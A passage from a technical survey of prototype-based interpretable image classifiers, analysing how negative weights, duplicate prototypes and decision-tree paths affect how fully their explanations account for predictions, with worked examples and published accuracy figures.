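| D | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| E | 2.2 | −1.1 | 0 | −3.3 |
| F | 1.6 | −0.8 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Sum | | 6.6 | 12.75 | 7.05 |

A, B and C have a logit share of 114% before the rewriting and 88% after it, so they appear to overshoot the score in one display and fall short of it in the other. Yet the two layers give the same probabilities for every image. The logit share therefore depends partly on how the weights are written. A share of the margin avoids this defect. For these three prototypes it is 160% in both versions, because both displays omit the same evidence for the rival.

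Every layer has an equivalent with no negative weights, so forbidding negative weights restricts a layer only if it must also be sparse. Suppose a prototype has a weight of 1 to its own class, −0.3 to one lookalike and 0 to the other 198 classes. Adding 0.3 to every weight removes the negative one, but the prototype now has 199 non-zero connections instead of two. In the sparse bird layer that Schlinge and colleagues measured, about 560 of the 2,800 non-zero weights were negative. If each belongs to a different prototype, removing them this way leaves about 113,000 non-zero weights, and a complete scoring sheet grows from 14 rows to about 565.

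A sparse non-negative layer therefore can't count this head as evidence against the clay-colored sparrow in particular. It can increase the weight connecting the Brewer's sparrow prototype to its own class, but this also raises the Brewer's sparrow's score relative to every other species.

ProtoPNet's L1 penalty determines which of the equivalent layers training should reach. If 100 or more of a prototype's 199 weights to other classes were negative, adding a small constant to all its weights would reduce the penalty without changing the training error, so training could not have finished. In a fully trained layer, at most 99 of those weights are therefore negative, and a negative weight to another class means that the prototype counts against that class compared with at least half of the others. This interpretation may be wrong if training stops early. Whether training finished also affects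 how to interpret the negative connections that Huang, Xue and colleagues found between prototypes and their own classes. A weight of −0.1 to a prototype's own class still favors that class over classes with weights of −0.5, but counts against it once the other weights have reached zero.

### Arguments for keeping negative evidence

Singh and Yow (2021), in *These do Not Look Like Those*, proposed NP-ProtoPNet, which deliberately keeps negative connections between prototypes and the classes they do not belong to. They tested it on chest X-rays of Covid-19 patients, pneumonia patients and healthy people, and reported accuracy on a par with the best non-interpretable networks. Classifying by elimination makes more sense here than for bird species, since ruling out two of the three classes leaves one. It also resembles how a doctor rules out possible diseases.

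Good accuracy with negative weights does not show that the network uses evidence it would lack without them. If a prototype's negative weights are equal, they are equivalent to zeros, so only differences between them could matter. With three classes, each prototype has two weights for other classes. A fair test would replace these two weights with their average, leave everything else the same, and count how many predictions change.

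Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni (2025) also argue for negative evidence in *ProtoArgNet*. Their network combines its prototypes into one map per class. As an illustration, they color the tail of a Baird's sparrow black in a photograph. The map for the correct class has a green overlay on the head, which supports the class, and a red one on the tail, which counts against it. An ordinary list of matching parts could leave out the tail.

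ProtoArgNet has 1,024 prototypes that all the classes share. It compares each prototype with the 49 cells of the encoded image and makes a map that keeps only the highest similarity, in the cell where it occurs. If several prototypes peak in the same cell, ProtoArgNet keeps only the strongest, so at most 49 prototypes can contribute to a prediction. A small neural network then combines these maps by adding and subtracting them, first into 400 intermediate maps and then into one map per class, which Ayoobi and colleagues call a super-prototype. A class's score is the sum of the 49 values in its super-prototype. Positive values appear in green and negative ones in red.

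Ayoobi and colleagues explain where the colors come from by translating the small network into an argumentation framework, a graph whose nodes represent arguments and whose links represent either support or attack. In the sparrow example, the beak and eye prototypes support one intermediate map, which in turn supports the sparrow class. The tail prototype supports a different intermediate map, which attacks the sparrow class. Because 400 intermediate maps are too many to follow, the method merges those that behave alike. On the birds, accuracy was 85.4% after merging removed 80% of the maps and fell to 85.1% when it removed 94%.

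ProtoArgNet was more accurate than all eight earlier prototype networks it was compared with. It reached 85.4% on the birds, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet and 83.6% for the best of the others, and 99.5% on scans of brain tumors, compared with 98.7% for the runner-up. But the experiments do not isolate the effect of attacks, because none of the variants tested removes only the negative values. Ayoobi and colleagues tested versions without super-prototypes (81.9% on the birds), with Euclidean distances instead of cosine similarities (82.7%), and with a fixed classifier instead of the small network (83.5%).

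ProtoArgNet's most striking result comes from an artificial task with grids of colored shapes, where the class depends on whether a triangle and a circle stand at opposite ends of the same row. ProtoArgNet scored 99.8% and the other networks about 50%, the same as guessing. The other networks fail because they record whether a shape is present but not where it is, and negative weights would not fix that.

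Red also has a reliable meaning only in comparison with other classes. Adding the same map to every class's super-prototype would change all the scores equally and leave every prediction unchanged, but it could turn the red tail green. Ayoobi and colleagues recommend comparing classes in their medical example. A radiologist who sees a red region on the map for meningioma, the predicted and benign tumor, can look at the same region on the maps for the other diagnoses. The region is green on the map for glioma, a malignant tumor, which is a reason to look more closely. This use of the display is sound because adding the same map to every class would not change the difference between any two of them. Ayoobi and colleagues support it with examples, not with a study of whether radiologists make better decisions.

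### Arguments for forbidding it

Researchers who avoid negative weights mostly argue that explanations are easier for users to understand without them. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk et al., 2021), which introduced ProtoPool, lists a "positive reasoning process" among the features that make the model easier to interpret, along with its smaller number of prototypes. If every weight is zero or positive, each row of the scoring sheet can only add points, so a pair of matching patches never counts against the class, as a user would expect. In a row with a negative weight, the same kind of picture is evidence against the class.

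Non-negative weights also mean that omitted rows can only raise the logit, so the user knows it is at least the sum of the listed contributions.

Soria and colleagues benefit from the same property when they calculate guarantees for PIP-Net, whose final layer is both sparse and non-negative. They first list every prototype with a non-zero connection to the predicted class, which determines that class's logit exactly. An unlisted prototype can then affect the decision only by raising a rival's score, and because PIP-Net's activations never exceed 1, it can raise that score by at most its weight for that rival. If the predicted class would still score highest with every unlisted prototype at its maximum, the prediction is certain. This method is convenient because the layer is sparse as well as non-negative. After the rewriting above, a dense layer has no negative weights either, but almost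 every prototype is connected to the predicted class, so the list is nearly as long as the full sheet.

Evidence against the predicted class can still affect the decision in a network with a non-negative layer. If the network predicts a clay-colored sparrow, any resemblance to a Brewer's sparrow adds points to the Brewer's sparrow and leaves the clay-colored sparrow's score sheet unchanged. A user who reads only the predicted class's score sheet therefore sees only support, however close the two scores were. This is a serious drawback of positive reasoning, and papers that recommend the approach rarely mention it. The positions for and against negative weights are closer than they seem, because both kinds of network can weigh evidence for a rival class. They disagree about whether a prototype should be allowed to lower the score of a particular lookalike class, and nobody has yet measured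 how much that ability improves accuracy when the rest of the network is held fixed.

### Displaying evidence against a class

Adding the largest negative contributions to the winner's sheet is an obvious remedy, but which contributions are negative also depends on the convention for the weights. The sheet for a bird species would have 1,990 negative rows with weights of 1 and −0.5, but none with weights of 1.5 and 0. Most of those 1,990 rows also lower the scores of nearly every other species by the same amount.

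Chen and colleagues' two sheets for the woodpecker show the rival species' score next to the winner's, so a user can see both the margin of 15.85 and the parts of the photograph that support the other species. The sheets work well if the other-class weights are close to zero. Otherwise they are misleading, because the prototypes of one species change the other's score without appearing on its sheet.

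A single sheet for the margin would handle both situations. Each row would show a prototype's activation multiplied by the difference between its weights to the two classes, and a final row would show the sum of the omitted rows. Rewriting the weights would not change any of these values. In the six-prototype example, the three largest rows by size are A (+4.5), B (+3.75) and E (−3.3). They add up to 4.95, and the other three prototypes add 2.1, for a margin of 7.05. The user would see the strongest evidence for each class and the total contribution of the prototypes left out.

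Each rival class needs its own sheet, so with 200 species, every photograph needs 199. Comparing the winner with the average class would take only one sheet, but even a very strong resemblance to one rival would barely affect the result. At ProtoPNet's starting weights, a prototype's average weight over the 200 classes is −0.4925. Relative to that average, its weight is 1.4925 for its own class and −0.0075 for each of the others. A sheet comparing the winner with the runner-up is more informative, although it covers only that rival.

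Missing parts are harder to show than misleading ones. If a species normally has a crest and the bird in the photograph doesn't, the crest prototype has a low activation and contributes little, so any ranking by size of contribution puts it near the bottom. The class loses points it would usually receive, but no row shows the loss. A display could calculate it by comparing each prototype's contribution with its average over the training images of that class. If the crest prototype usually contributes 5 points and now contributes 0.6, the display could show a shortfall of 4.4.

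The text classifier ProtoTEx offers a different solution. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022) says that its positive prototypes represent the presence of features that support a class, and its negative prototypes represent their absence. Its developers designed it to separate propaganda from other sentences, and with only two classes, evidence against one is evidence for the other. The researchers who adapted it to logical fallacies had to extend it to several classes, where a missing feature rules out one fallacy without indicating which of the others is present. Decision trees of prototypes can also use a part's absence as evidence, because each branch records whether the network found the part.

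## Prototypes that duplicate one another

Evidence in favor of a class can also mislead the user, because several of the prototypes listed may represent the same feature. ProtoPNet gives every bird species ten prototypes, however many distinctive parts the species has. If a woodpecker is easiest to recognize by its red head, several of its ten prototypes may come to represent that head.

Training does little to prevent duplicate prototypes. *This Looks Better than That* (Willard, Mokel and colleagues, 2024) describes two terms that training adds to the classification error. The cluster term is low when each image has a patch close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation term keeps patches away from the prototypes of other classes. Neither depends on the distance between two prototypes of the same class. Each of a class's ten prototypes also starts with a weight of 1, so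 all ten can raise the score by matching the feature that appears most reliably in that class's photographs. The L1 penalty does not remove copies either, and would not even if it applied to own-class weights, because six weights of 1 would incur the same penalty as a single weight of 6.

The step that moves each prototype onto a training patch can then turn near-copies into exact copies, because prototypes that lie close together may have the same nearest patch. Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* that prototype networks are hard to comprehend partly because they contain so many prototypes. In the appendix, they estimate how many are distinct in the most accurate 10% of the networks they trained. In ProtoPNets for whole bird photographs, 63% to 82% of the prototypes remained distinct when the network compared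 vectors by Euclidean distance, as the original ProtoPNet does. Only 29% to 39% did when it used cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors. A network that starts with 2,000 prototypes would therefore end up with roughly 1,270 to 1,640 distinct ones using Euclidean distance and 580 to 780 using cosine similarity.

The copies don't seem to reduce accuracy. With a ResNet-50 encoder, the best cosine network had 829 distinct prototypes and reached 86.5% accuracy, while the best Euclidean network had 1,682 and reached 84.5%. These counts treat two prototypes as copies only if they share a patch. Prototypes showing the heads of two different woodpeckers count as distinct, so including near-copies would probably raise the percentages of duplicates.

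### One reason counted six times

Suppose a class has ten prototypes, all with a weight of 1. Six are near-copies of the same head, each with an activation of 3. The other four represent different parts and each have an activation of 2. The logit is 6 × 3 + 4 × 2 = 26. A display of the three largest contributions shows the head three times and has a logit share of 9/26, or 35%.

The display could instead group the six copies into one row that shows the head once and gives their combined contribution of 18 points, or 69% of the logit.

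| Display | Points shown | Logit share |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the head | 9 of 26 | 35% |
| One copy and two other parts | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| The six copies as one row | 18 of 26 | 69% |
| The six copies as one row, and two other parts | 22 of 26 | 85% |

A display of three different parts also needs to include the copies' joint contribution. Without it, the display accounts for less of the logit than three pictures of the same head. Grouping requires no retraining. The row adds up the copies' actual contributions, so the sum is exact even if their activations differ slightly, although the picture is approximate. Even the display that accounts for 85% of the logit does not account for the decision.

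The number of copies acts as a hidden weight. Each head prototype has a class connection of 1, but the class's logit falls by 6 points whenever the head's activation falls by 1. If a branch partly covers the head and its activation drops from 3 to 1, the logit falls from 26 to 14, and a rival class with 20 points wins. With only one head prototype, the branch would have lowered the logit by 2 points. A single prototype with a weight of 6 could have given the head the same importance, so the duplication isn't necessarily a mistake. But a user who sees three head rows may take them for three independent reasons, even though their activations all fall together when the head is covered.

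With more prototypes per class, a few rows usually account for less of the score. *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) prints two scoring sheets with four rows each for ST-ProtoPNet, a model that adds the scores of two ProtoPNets. One is trained so that prototypes of different classes resemble each other, and the other so that they differ. For a photograph of a car, the four rows account for 16.4 of 34.5 points, or 48%. For a dog, they account for 3.7 of 71.5 points, or 5%. The dog network uses cosine similarity, which never exceeds 1, and each printed row contributes about 0.92 points, so it would take about 78 such rows to reach the total.

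Many of those rows may duplicate one another. In the ST-ProtoPNets that Moffett and colleagues trained on dog images with cosine similarity, 22% to 42% of the prototypes remained distinct. Their encoders were different, but at that rate the 78 rows would show 17 to 33 different patches. If these patches contributed equally, grouping the copies would raise the share of four rows to 12% to 24%, so the four rows would still omit most of the score.

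### Pruning removes background, not copies

ProtoPNet's own pruning step finds the six training patches nearest to each prototype and deletes the prototype if fewer than three come from its own class. It does not check for duplicates. Background prototypes tend to fail this test because leaves and sky look alike in photographs of many species, but six copies of a distinctive head all pass. If two of the four other prototypes in the example were background, pruning would reduce the logit from 26 to 22 and raise the share of the three head rows from 35% to 41%, but the user would still see the same head three times.

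Wang and colleagues measured how pruning affected accuracy, using cropped bird photographs and a VGG-19 encoder. They tested the original ProtoPNet and each of their two training methods separately.

| Network | Accuracy before pruning | After pruning | After retraining the final layer | Prototypes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 78.2% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 666 |
| Prototypes of different classes differ | 78.6% | 74.4% | 78.3% | 701 |
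| Prototypes of different classes resemble each other | 79.7% | 74.7% | 79.4% | 409 |

If the original ProtoPNet began with the usual 2,000 prototypes, it kept 1,334. Pruning cost it 3.8 points of accuracy, and retraining only the final layer recovered 3.6 of them. The deleted prototypes had therefore influenced predictions, but new weights on the remaining ones could replace almost everything they added. (Pruning removed far fewer in Schlinge and colleagues' experiment, which used a different encoder.)

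Pruning also deletes useful prototypes. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, examined the prototypes that pruning removed and concluded that about 30% of them represented meaningful parts of the object. A wing that looks the same in several species fails the pruning test, as a patch of sky does, because it isn't specific to one species.

### Merging prototypes that activate alike

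Rymarczyk and colleagues therefore merge prototypes instead of deleting them. Their method, ProtoPShare, starts from a trained ProtoPNet and computes how similarly each pair of prototypes, *p* and *q*, responds to the training images:

similarity of *p* and *q* = 1 / (sum over all training images of (*a*(*p*) − *a*(*q*))²)

The method merges the most similar pairs of prototypes by deleting one prototype, *p*, from each pair and adding its weights to those of the other, *q*. It then retrains the final layer briefly and repeats the process. The most accurate version merges about 5% of the prototypes in each round.

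If *p* and *q* always have the same activation, merging them leaves every logit unchanged. Otherwise, the logit of class *k* changes by *w*(*k*,*p*) · (*a*(*q*) − *a*(*p*)), so the formula favors the pairs for which this change is smallest. In the example with six heads, merging would leave one head prototype with a weight of 6. The logit would still be 26, and the three largest rows would account for 85% of it. Deleting five heads instead would reduce the logit to 11, and the three largest rows would account for 64% of it, but this would be a different classifier that relies much less on the head.

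ProtoPShare mainly shares prototypes between classes, which does not shorten a class's scoring sheet. In one case, it merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into a single prototype of a belly brighter than the wings. This reduced the total number of prototypes by 17, but only one species had contributed two of them, so only its sheet became a row shorter. On each of the other 16 sheets, the shared prototype replaced the original one.

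With a ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPShare reduced 2,000 prototypes to 400 by merging and reached an accuracy of 74.7%. A ProtoPNet trained from the start with 400 prototypes, two per class, was less accurate, at 72.6%, but its scores are easier to account for. Two rows of an explanation would cover all the contributions from a class's own prototypes, whereas a class in ProtoPShare may still depend on ten prototypes.

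When one picture represents a whole group of merged prototypes, it also matters whether people find those prototypes alike. Rymarczyk and colleagues asked 57 people which pair of prototypes was more consistent, the one their formula rated most similar or the one with the closest vectors. Of 285 answers, 195 favored the first pair, 61 favored the second, and 29 were undecided. They also prove that merging cannot change a prediction whose margin is large enough. But the proof requires merged prototypes to have nearby vectors, and they consider the method's main advantage to be that it can find similar prototypes with distant vectors.

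### Sharing prototypes from the start

ProtoPool, from the same group, learns which classes share a prototype during training, so it does not need to merge any afterwards. Each class has ten slots, and all classes fill their slots from one pool of 202 prototypes for the birds. At first, a slot holds a mixture of the whole pool. The proportion of prototype *i* in the mixture is

exp((*q*(*i*) + *η*(*i*)) / *τ*) / (sum of exp((*q*(*m*) + *η*(*m*)) / *τ*) over all prototypes *m*)

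where *q*(*i*) is a learned preference, *η*(*i*) is random noise that lets the slot try different prototypes, and *τ* is a temperature. This formula is known as Gumbel-Softmax. As training lowers the temperature towards zero, one proportion approaches 1 and the others approach 0, so each slot ends up with a single prototype.

Without a further constraint, one prototype could fill several slots of the same class, so Rymarczyk et al. add an orthogonality loss, which sums the cosine similarity between the mixtures of every two slots in a class. Each pair of slots with the same prototype adds 1 to the loss, so six such slots, which form 15 pairs, add 15. Removing this loss reduced accuracy from 85.5% to 82.4% on the birds and from 88.9% to 86.8% on the cars, which suggests that repeated prototypes waste capacity.

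The loss compares assignments, not the prototypes themselves. If the pool contained six slightly different vectors for the same head, a class could put them in six slots at no cost. A small pool leaves less room for such copies but does not exclude them. Rymarczyk et al. list these results for the birds with a ResNet-34 encoder:

| Network | Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5% |
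| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3% |

ProtoPool has about an eighth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and is slightly more accurate, but its scoring sheets are not necessarily shorter. If the ten slots of a class hold ten different parts that contribute equally, three rows give the user three separate reasons but account for only 30% of the logit, less than the three copies of one head account for in the example.

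Rymarczyk et al. report that an average of 2.73 classes share each prototype on the cars, which conflicts with this account. With 196 classes, ten different prototypes per class and a pool of 195, the average would be about 10. An average of 2.73 would mean fewer than three different prototypes per class, so three rows could show a class's entire logit. But the slots would then have to contain many repeats, which the orthogonality loss is supposed to prevent. Rymarczyk et al. may have calculated the average differently.

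### Spreading prototypes over the object

*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) describes a method that discourages duplicates by changing how a class obtains its prototypes. The method first separates the object from the background, then uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm to divide the object's patches roughly equally among the prototypes of its class. Each prototype moves towards the average of its patches. If a class has ten prototypes, six of them could all represent the head only if about six tenths of the object's patches came from the head.

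With the larger of two encoders, going from three to five prototypes per class raised the method's score on cars from 91.3% to 93.6%, and ProtoPNet's from 86.5% to 86.8%. With the smaller encoder, ProtoPNet gained more than the method did (1.4 points against 0.6). If ProtoPNet's two additional prototypes were mostly copies, that would explain why it gained so little with the larger encoder, but not why it gained more than the method with the smaller one.

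The paper measures copies with a distinctiveness score. For each test image, it draws a box around the place where each prototype has its highest similarity, and calculates the overlap of every two boxes as their shared area divided by their combined area. The score is 1 minus the average overlap. In the example with six heads, 15 of the 45 pairs would overlap completely, and if the other pairs did not overlap at all, the score would be 67%. The method scored between 93% and 97% on the birds. (The published pseudocode also compares each prototype with itself, which would limit the score to 80% for five prototypes, so the actual calculation presumably left those comparisons out.)

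A high score means that the prototypes match different places, but not necessarily different features. Two prototypes of the same stripes count as distinct if one peaks on the left wing and the other on the right. The score ignores the weights, so it does not measure how much of the logit the displayed prototypes account for. That share depends mostly on the number of prototypes per class. For an American pipit, the paper prints three rows, worth 2.92, 2.33 and 2.71 points, then an ellipsis and no total. If the class has five prototypes and the two hidden ones contribute about as much as the others, the three rows account for about 60% of the logit. The same calculation applies to a ProtoPNet with five prototypes per class, even if some of them are copies.

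### Counting distinct prototypes

Published prototype counts often include duplicates. Moffett and colleagues note that earlier papers report the number of prototypes a network started with, which is an upper limit on the number of different patches. They counted the different patches that remained at the end for every network they trained. In ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, at least 97.6% of the prototypes were still distinct.

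In the earlier version of this work, Willard and colleagues proposed a sparsity score for the number of "unique prototypes". For prototypes that cover a single patch, the score is the number of classes divided by the number of prototypes. The formula has no rule for recognising copies, so the score depends on whether someone has removed them first. One of the networks has 253 prototypes for 200 bird species, which gives a score of 79%. Each network began with the same number of prototypes for every class, so this one must have started with a multiple of 200, and Willard and colleagues had probably removed copies before calculating the score.

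That network reached 86.2% accuracy on whole bird photographs, 0.2 points below the one tuned for accuracy alone. If every species has at least one prototype of its own, at least 147 of the 200 have exactly one. For those species, a single row could account for everything the class's own prototypes contribute, as long as it included the contributions of any copies still in the network. If other classes' prototypes contributed little, the user would then see nearly the whole logit, but the explanation would consist of a resemblance to one prototype.

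## Decision trees of prototypes

A decision tree uses each prototype as a yes-or-no question about the photograph, such as whether the bird has a red throat, and the answers lead to a class. It doesn't add up contributions and has no class connections or logits, so there is no logit share to calculate. The explanation is the path of questions and answers that led to the class. A path of eight or nine steps can completely account for a prediction among 200 species, but only if the tree follows a single path.

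Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, introduced ProtoTree, which later prototype trees adapt or criticise. Its encoder produces the same 7-by-7 grid of patch vectors as ProtoPNet's. Each inner node of the tree holds one prototype and has two branches, the right one for "present" and the left one for "absent". If *d* is the distance from the prototype to the nearest patch vector,

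probability of the right branch = exp(−*d*)

and the left branch gets the rest. An exact match gives the right branch a probability of 1, a distance of 0.69 gives it 0.5, and a distance of 2.3 gives it 0.1.

During training the tree is soft, which means that every photograph follows both branches at every node, weighted by these probabilities. It therefore reaches every leaf (the end points of the tree) with some probability, which is the product of the branch probabilities along the way. Each leaf holds a learned probability for every class, and these numbers are the same for all photographs. The output is an average over the leaves:

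probability of class *k* = sum over all leaves of (path probability × the leaf's probability for class *k*)

For example, an invented tree with three prototypes checks for a red crown, then a barred back, then a hooked beak, and each leaf gives one class a probability of 1. In one photograph, the three prototypes have similarities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9.

| Path | Class at the leaf | Path probability |
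|---|---|---|
| Red crown present | Woodpecker | 0.30 |
| Crown absent, barred back present | Woodpecker | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Crown absent, back absent, hooked beak present | Shrike | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378 |
| Crown absent, back absent, beak absent | Sparrow | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042 |

The soft tree predicts a woodpecker, with a probability of 0.58, although the most probable single path ends at the shrike.

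### When the path is a complete account

Nauta and colleagues propose two ways of turning the trained tree into a hard one, in which a single leaf determines the output. Greedy routing takes the right branch if its probability is above 0.5 and the left branch otherwise. The other method calculates the probability of every path and picks the most probable one. In the example, both methods predict a shrike.

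Under greedy routing, the path alone determines the tree's output. If the crown and back prototypes have similarities of at most 0.5 and the beak prototype has a similarity above 0.5, the tree predicts a shrike, whatever else the photograph contains. The path is therefore a sufficient explanation of the prediction, and it rules out every other class.

With the best-path method, the output again comes from one leaf, but the steps on the path don't show why that path was chosen. The method picks the path with the highest probability, and the probabilities of the other paths depend on prototypes that the user does not see. The exception is a path with a probability above 0.5, which must be the best one because all the path probabilities sum to 1. A path with eight nodes has a probability above 0.5 if each of its branches has a probability of at least 0.92.

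Under soft routing, the most probable path accounts for a share of the output equal to its probability. If a photograph follows that path through eight nodes with probability 0.9 at each, the path's share is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the other leaves supply the remaining 57%. With probability 0.99 at each node, the path's share is 92%.

These are the results for birds and cars, averaged over five training runs:

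| | Birds (200 classes) | Cars (196 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree height before pruning | 9 | 11 |
| Prototypes before pruning | 511 | 2,047 |
| Prototypes after pruning | 202 | 195 |
| Average path length (range) | 8.3 (3 to 9) | 8.6 (4 to 11) |
| Accuracy, soft | 82.20% | 86.58% |
| Accuracy, best path | 82.19% | 86.58% |
| Accuracy, greedy | 82.07% | 86.43% |
| Accuracy, average of five trees | 87.2% | 91.5% |

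Giving a complete account of each prediction therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.1 points, the difference between soft and greedy routing. The greedy tree predicts the same class as the soft tree for 98.7% of the bird test images, and the best path does so for 99.9%.

The second figure would be about as high even if the best path carried little of the probability. After training, most leaves are either nearly certain of one class or almost undecided between all of them. Pruning removes the undecided leaves, defined as those that give no class a probability above 0.01, along with the nodes that led to them. A binary tree has one more leaf than it has inner nodes, so a bird tree with 202 prototypes, one per inner node, has 203 leaves for 200 species. If every species has exactly one leaf, and that leaf is certain, the probability of a species is the probability of its path. The best path then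 leads to the soft tree's prediction even if its probability is only 0.1. The invented tree behaves differently because the woodpecker's probability is split between two leaves. A user who sees the best path of a real ProtoTree will nearly always see the class the soft tree predicts, but also needs the path probability to know how much of the output the path explains.

Nauta and colleagues compare the nine prototypes on the longest path through the bird tree with the 2,000 that a user of ProtoPNet would have to analyse. This comparison is fair for the decision but overstates the difference for a single logit, which may depend on only about 14 prototypes in a sparse layer. The accuracies are harder to compare. ProtoTree's 82.2% on the birds is 3 points higher than ProtoPNet's accuracy, but ProtoTree used a larger encoder, pretrained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs.

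### Absent parts as evidence

Each left branch means that a part is missing, and the explanation shows this step like any other. A linear layer's scoring sheet has no row for a missing part. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

Checking an absence takes more work than comparing two matching patches. An absence is a claim about all 49 patches, so the user has to search the whole photograph for anything similar to the prototype. The search can show that the stripe is missing, that the bird's head is turned so a stripe wouldn't be visible, or that the network made an error by failing to match a clear stripe. The display could help by marking the nearest patch, which the network has already found, and giving its similarity. The user could then tell a close call at 0.49 from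 a similarity of 0.01, which greedy routing treats the same way.

The user also has to know what to search for. Nauta and colleagues found that it was not always clear why the model considered an image similar to a prototype. In a photograph of a tree swallow, for example, one prototype may have matched the white chest or a curved branch. When the model reports such a prototype as absent, the user doesn't know whether to look for a color or a shape. The root's prototype appears in every explanation, but prototypes near the root tend to be the least clear, perhaps because they have to divide many species into two groups.

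Even so, showing users that a prototype is absent can expose a bad reason for a classification. One ProtoTree distinguishes the gray catbird from the black tern by whether the photograph contains a green leaf, because the training photographs usually show terns against sky or water. A user who sees "no green leaf" as a step towards "black tern" can confirm that the leaf is absent and also see that this has nothing to do with the bird.

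The absence of a feature is useful only when few candidates remain. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from NeSyViT, a model that has no prototypes and extracts logical rules from an image classifier. One of its rules classifies an image as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. A photograph of a beach would also satisfy that rule, so the rule makes sense only if the alternatives are kitchens. In a tree, the earlier steps narrow the choice, so the user has to read an absence together with those steps.

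In pilot studies for *HIVE*, a full ProtoTree with 511 nodes and up to ten steps overwhelmed participants. The researchers therefore showed people the model's decisions up to the last two nodes and asked them only whether the prototypes at those nodes were present or absent, which led to one of four classes. They report a gap between human and model judgments of similarity for both ProtoTree and ProtoPNet. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* objects that *HIVE* asks for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable because people differ greatly in how they quantify vague concepts. This objection is weaker for a choice between present and absent.

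*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) asked 15 people to guess a class from its prototypes. They were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree. The paper attributes the difference to ProtoTree prototypes that had no recognisable meaning. Part of the difference may also come from the task. A prototype in a tree need not belong to the class at the end of the path, and a prototype marked absent on that path shows a part that the class usually lacks.

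### Steps that a path does not need

A complete path can still contain more than the prediction requires. In the invented tree, suppose a photograph shows no red crown but a clearly barred back, so greedy routing predicts a woodpecker after two steps. The step about the crown is superfluous because the tree would also have predicted a woodpecker if the crown had been present, so the barred back alone guarantees the prediction. On the path to the shrike, every step is necessary. Dropping "no red crown" or "no barred back" would leave the woodpecker possible, and dropping the hooked beak would leave the sparrow possible.

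*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) studies this problem in ordinary decision trees. Its algorithm looks for a minimal sufficient set of conditions, which guarantees the prediction but would not if any one condition were removed. To test a step, the algorithm lets that step's answer vary while keeping the rest of the path fixed, and checks whether the tree could then reach a leaf with a different class. If it could not, the step is redundant. Soria and colleagues apply the same idea of a minimal sufficient set to linear final layers.

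Even well-built trees can contain redundant steps. Izza and colleagues consider a rule with four yes-or-no features, which is true if the first two are both "yes" or the last two are both "yes". Removing any node from their tree for this rule would make it less accurate. Yet for an input with the answers yes, no, yes, yes, the path lists all four conditions, although the last two are enough. With more pairs of features, the path can become arbitrarily long while two conditions still suffice.

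Such steps are common in practice. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 80 public datasets with two standard programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths contained redundant steps with one program and 46.9% with the other. One tree classified mushrooms with 100% accuracy, and 80% of its paths contained redundant steps. Removing the redundant steps took a fraction of a second per tree on average.

This result comes from tables of data, not photographs, and probably doesn't carry over to ProtoTree on the birds. Almost every node in that tree has a distinct prototype, so the rest of the path doesn't limit what can happen at the nodes in the branch not taken. A step is then redundant only if all the leaves on the other side of it predict the same class as the path. If each of the 200 species has a leaf, this can hardly ever happen, because there are only about 203 leaves. The results on a dataset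 of letters of the alphabet, which has 26 classes, are consistent with this, since only 1% of the paths were redundant with one program and 6% with the other.

The length of ProtoTree's paths therefore comes mainly from the number of classes. Separating 200 equally common species with yes-or-no questions takes at least log₂ 200 = 7.6 steps on average, and ProtoTree uses 8.3. This argument treats every combination of answers as possible, but real birds show far fewer. Some steps may therefore be necessary by this definition even though they are unnecessary for every real bird.

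In trees with few classes, the last step on a path is more likely to leave the prediction unchanged. *An interpretable framework using foundation models for fish sex identification* (2026) describes FishProtoNet, a three-level prototype tree that classifies delta smelt, a small fish, as female or male. Its explanations show each prototype on the path and label it "Present" or "Absent". If all three levels are full, the tree has seven prototypes and eight leaves for only two classes. When both leaves below a node favor the same sex, the last step changes the probability but not the prediction, so a reader who wants to know only why the model chose "female" can ignore that step.

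### Several trees and more complex leaves

Averaging the predictions of five ProtoTrees raises the accuracy on the birds from 82.2% to 87.2%, but it also gives the user several times as much to read. The five trees have 1,008 prototypes in total, and a single prediction can involve up to 45 steps and would average about 42. No single path guarantees the combined prediction. If the trees are hard and each leaf assigns all its probability to one class, three trees that agree determine the prediction, so three paths with about 25 steps in total are sufficient. When no three trees agree, the user needs more paths.

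Later trees reach a higher accuracy with a single tree, but their paths explain less. *ViT-NeT* (Kim, Ko and Nam, 2022) replaces the encoder with a vision transformer, in which each patch vector can take in information from the whole image. It also routes softly and sums over all its leaves. Unlike in ProtoTree, a small network transforms the patch vectors along each branch, so deeper nodes compare their prototypes with altered vectors. A ProtoTree leaf stores fixed class probabilities, whereas a ViT-NeT leaf calculates them from the transformed patch vectors and the encoder's description of the whole image. Even with hard routing, two photographs could therefore take the same path to the same leaf and receive different classes.

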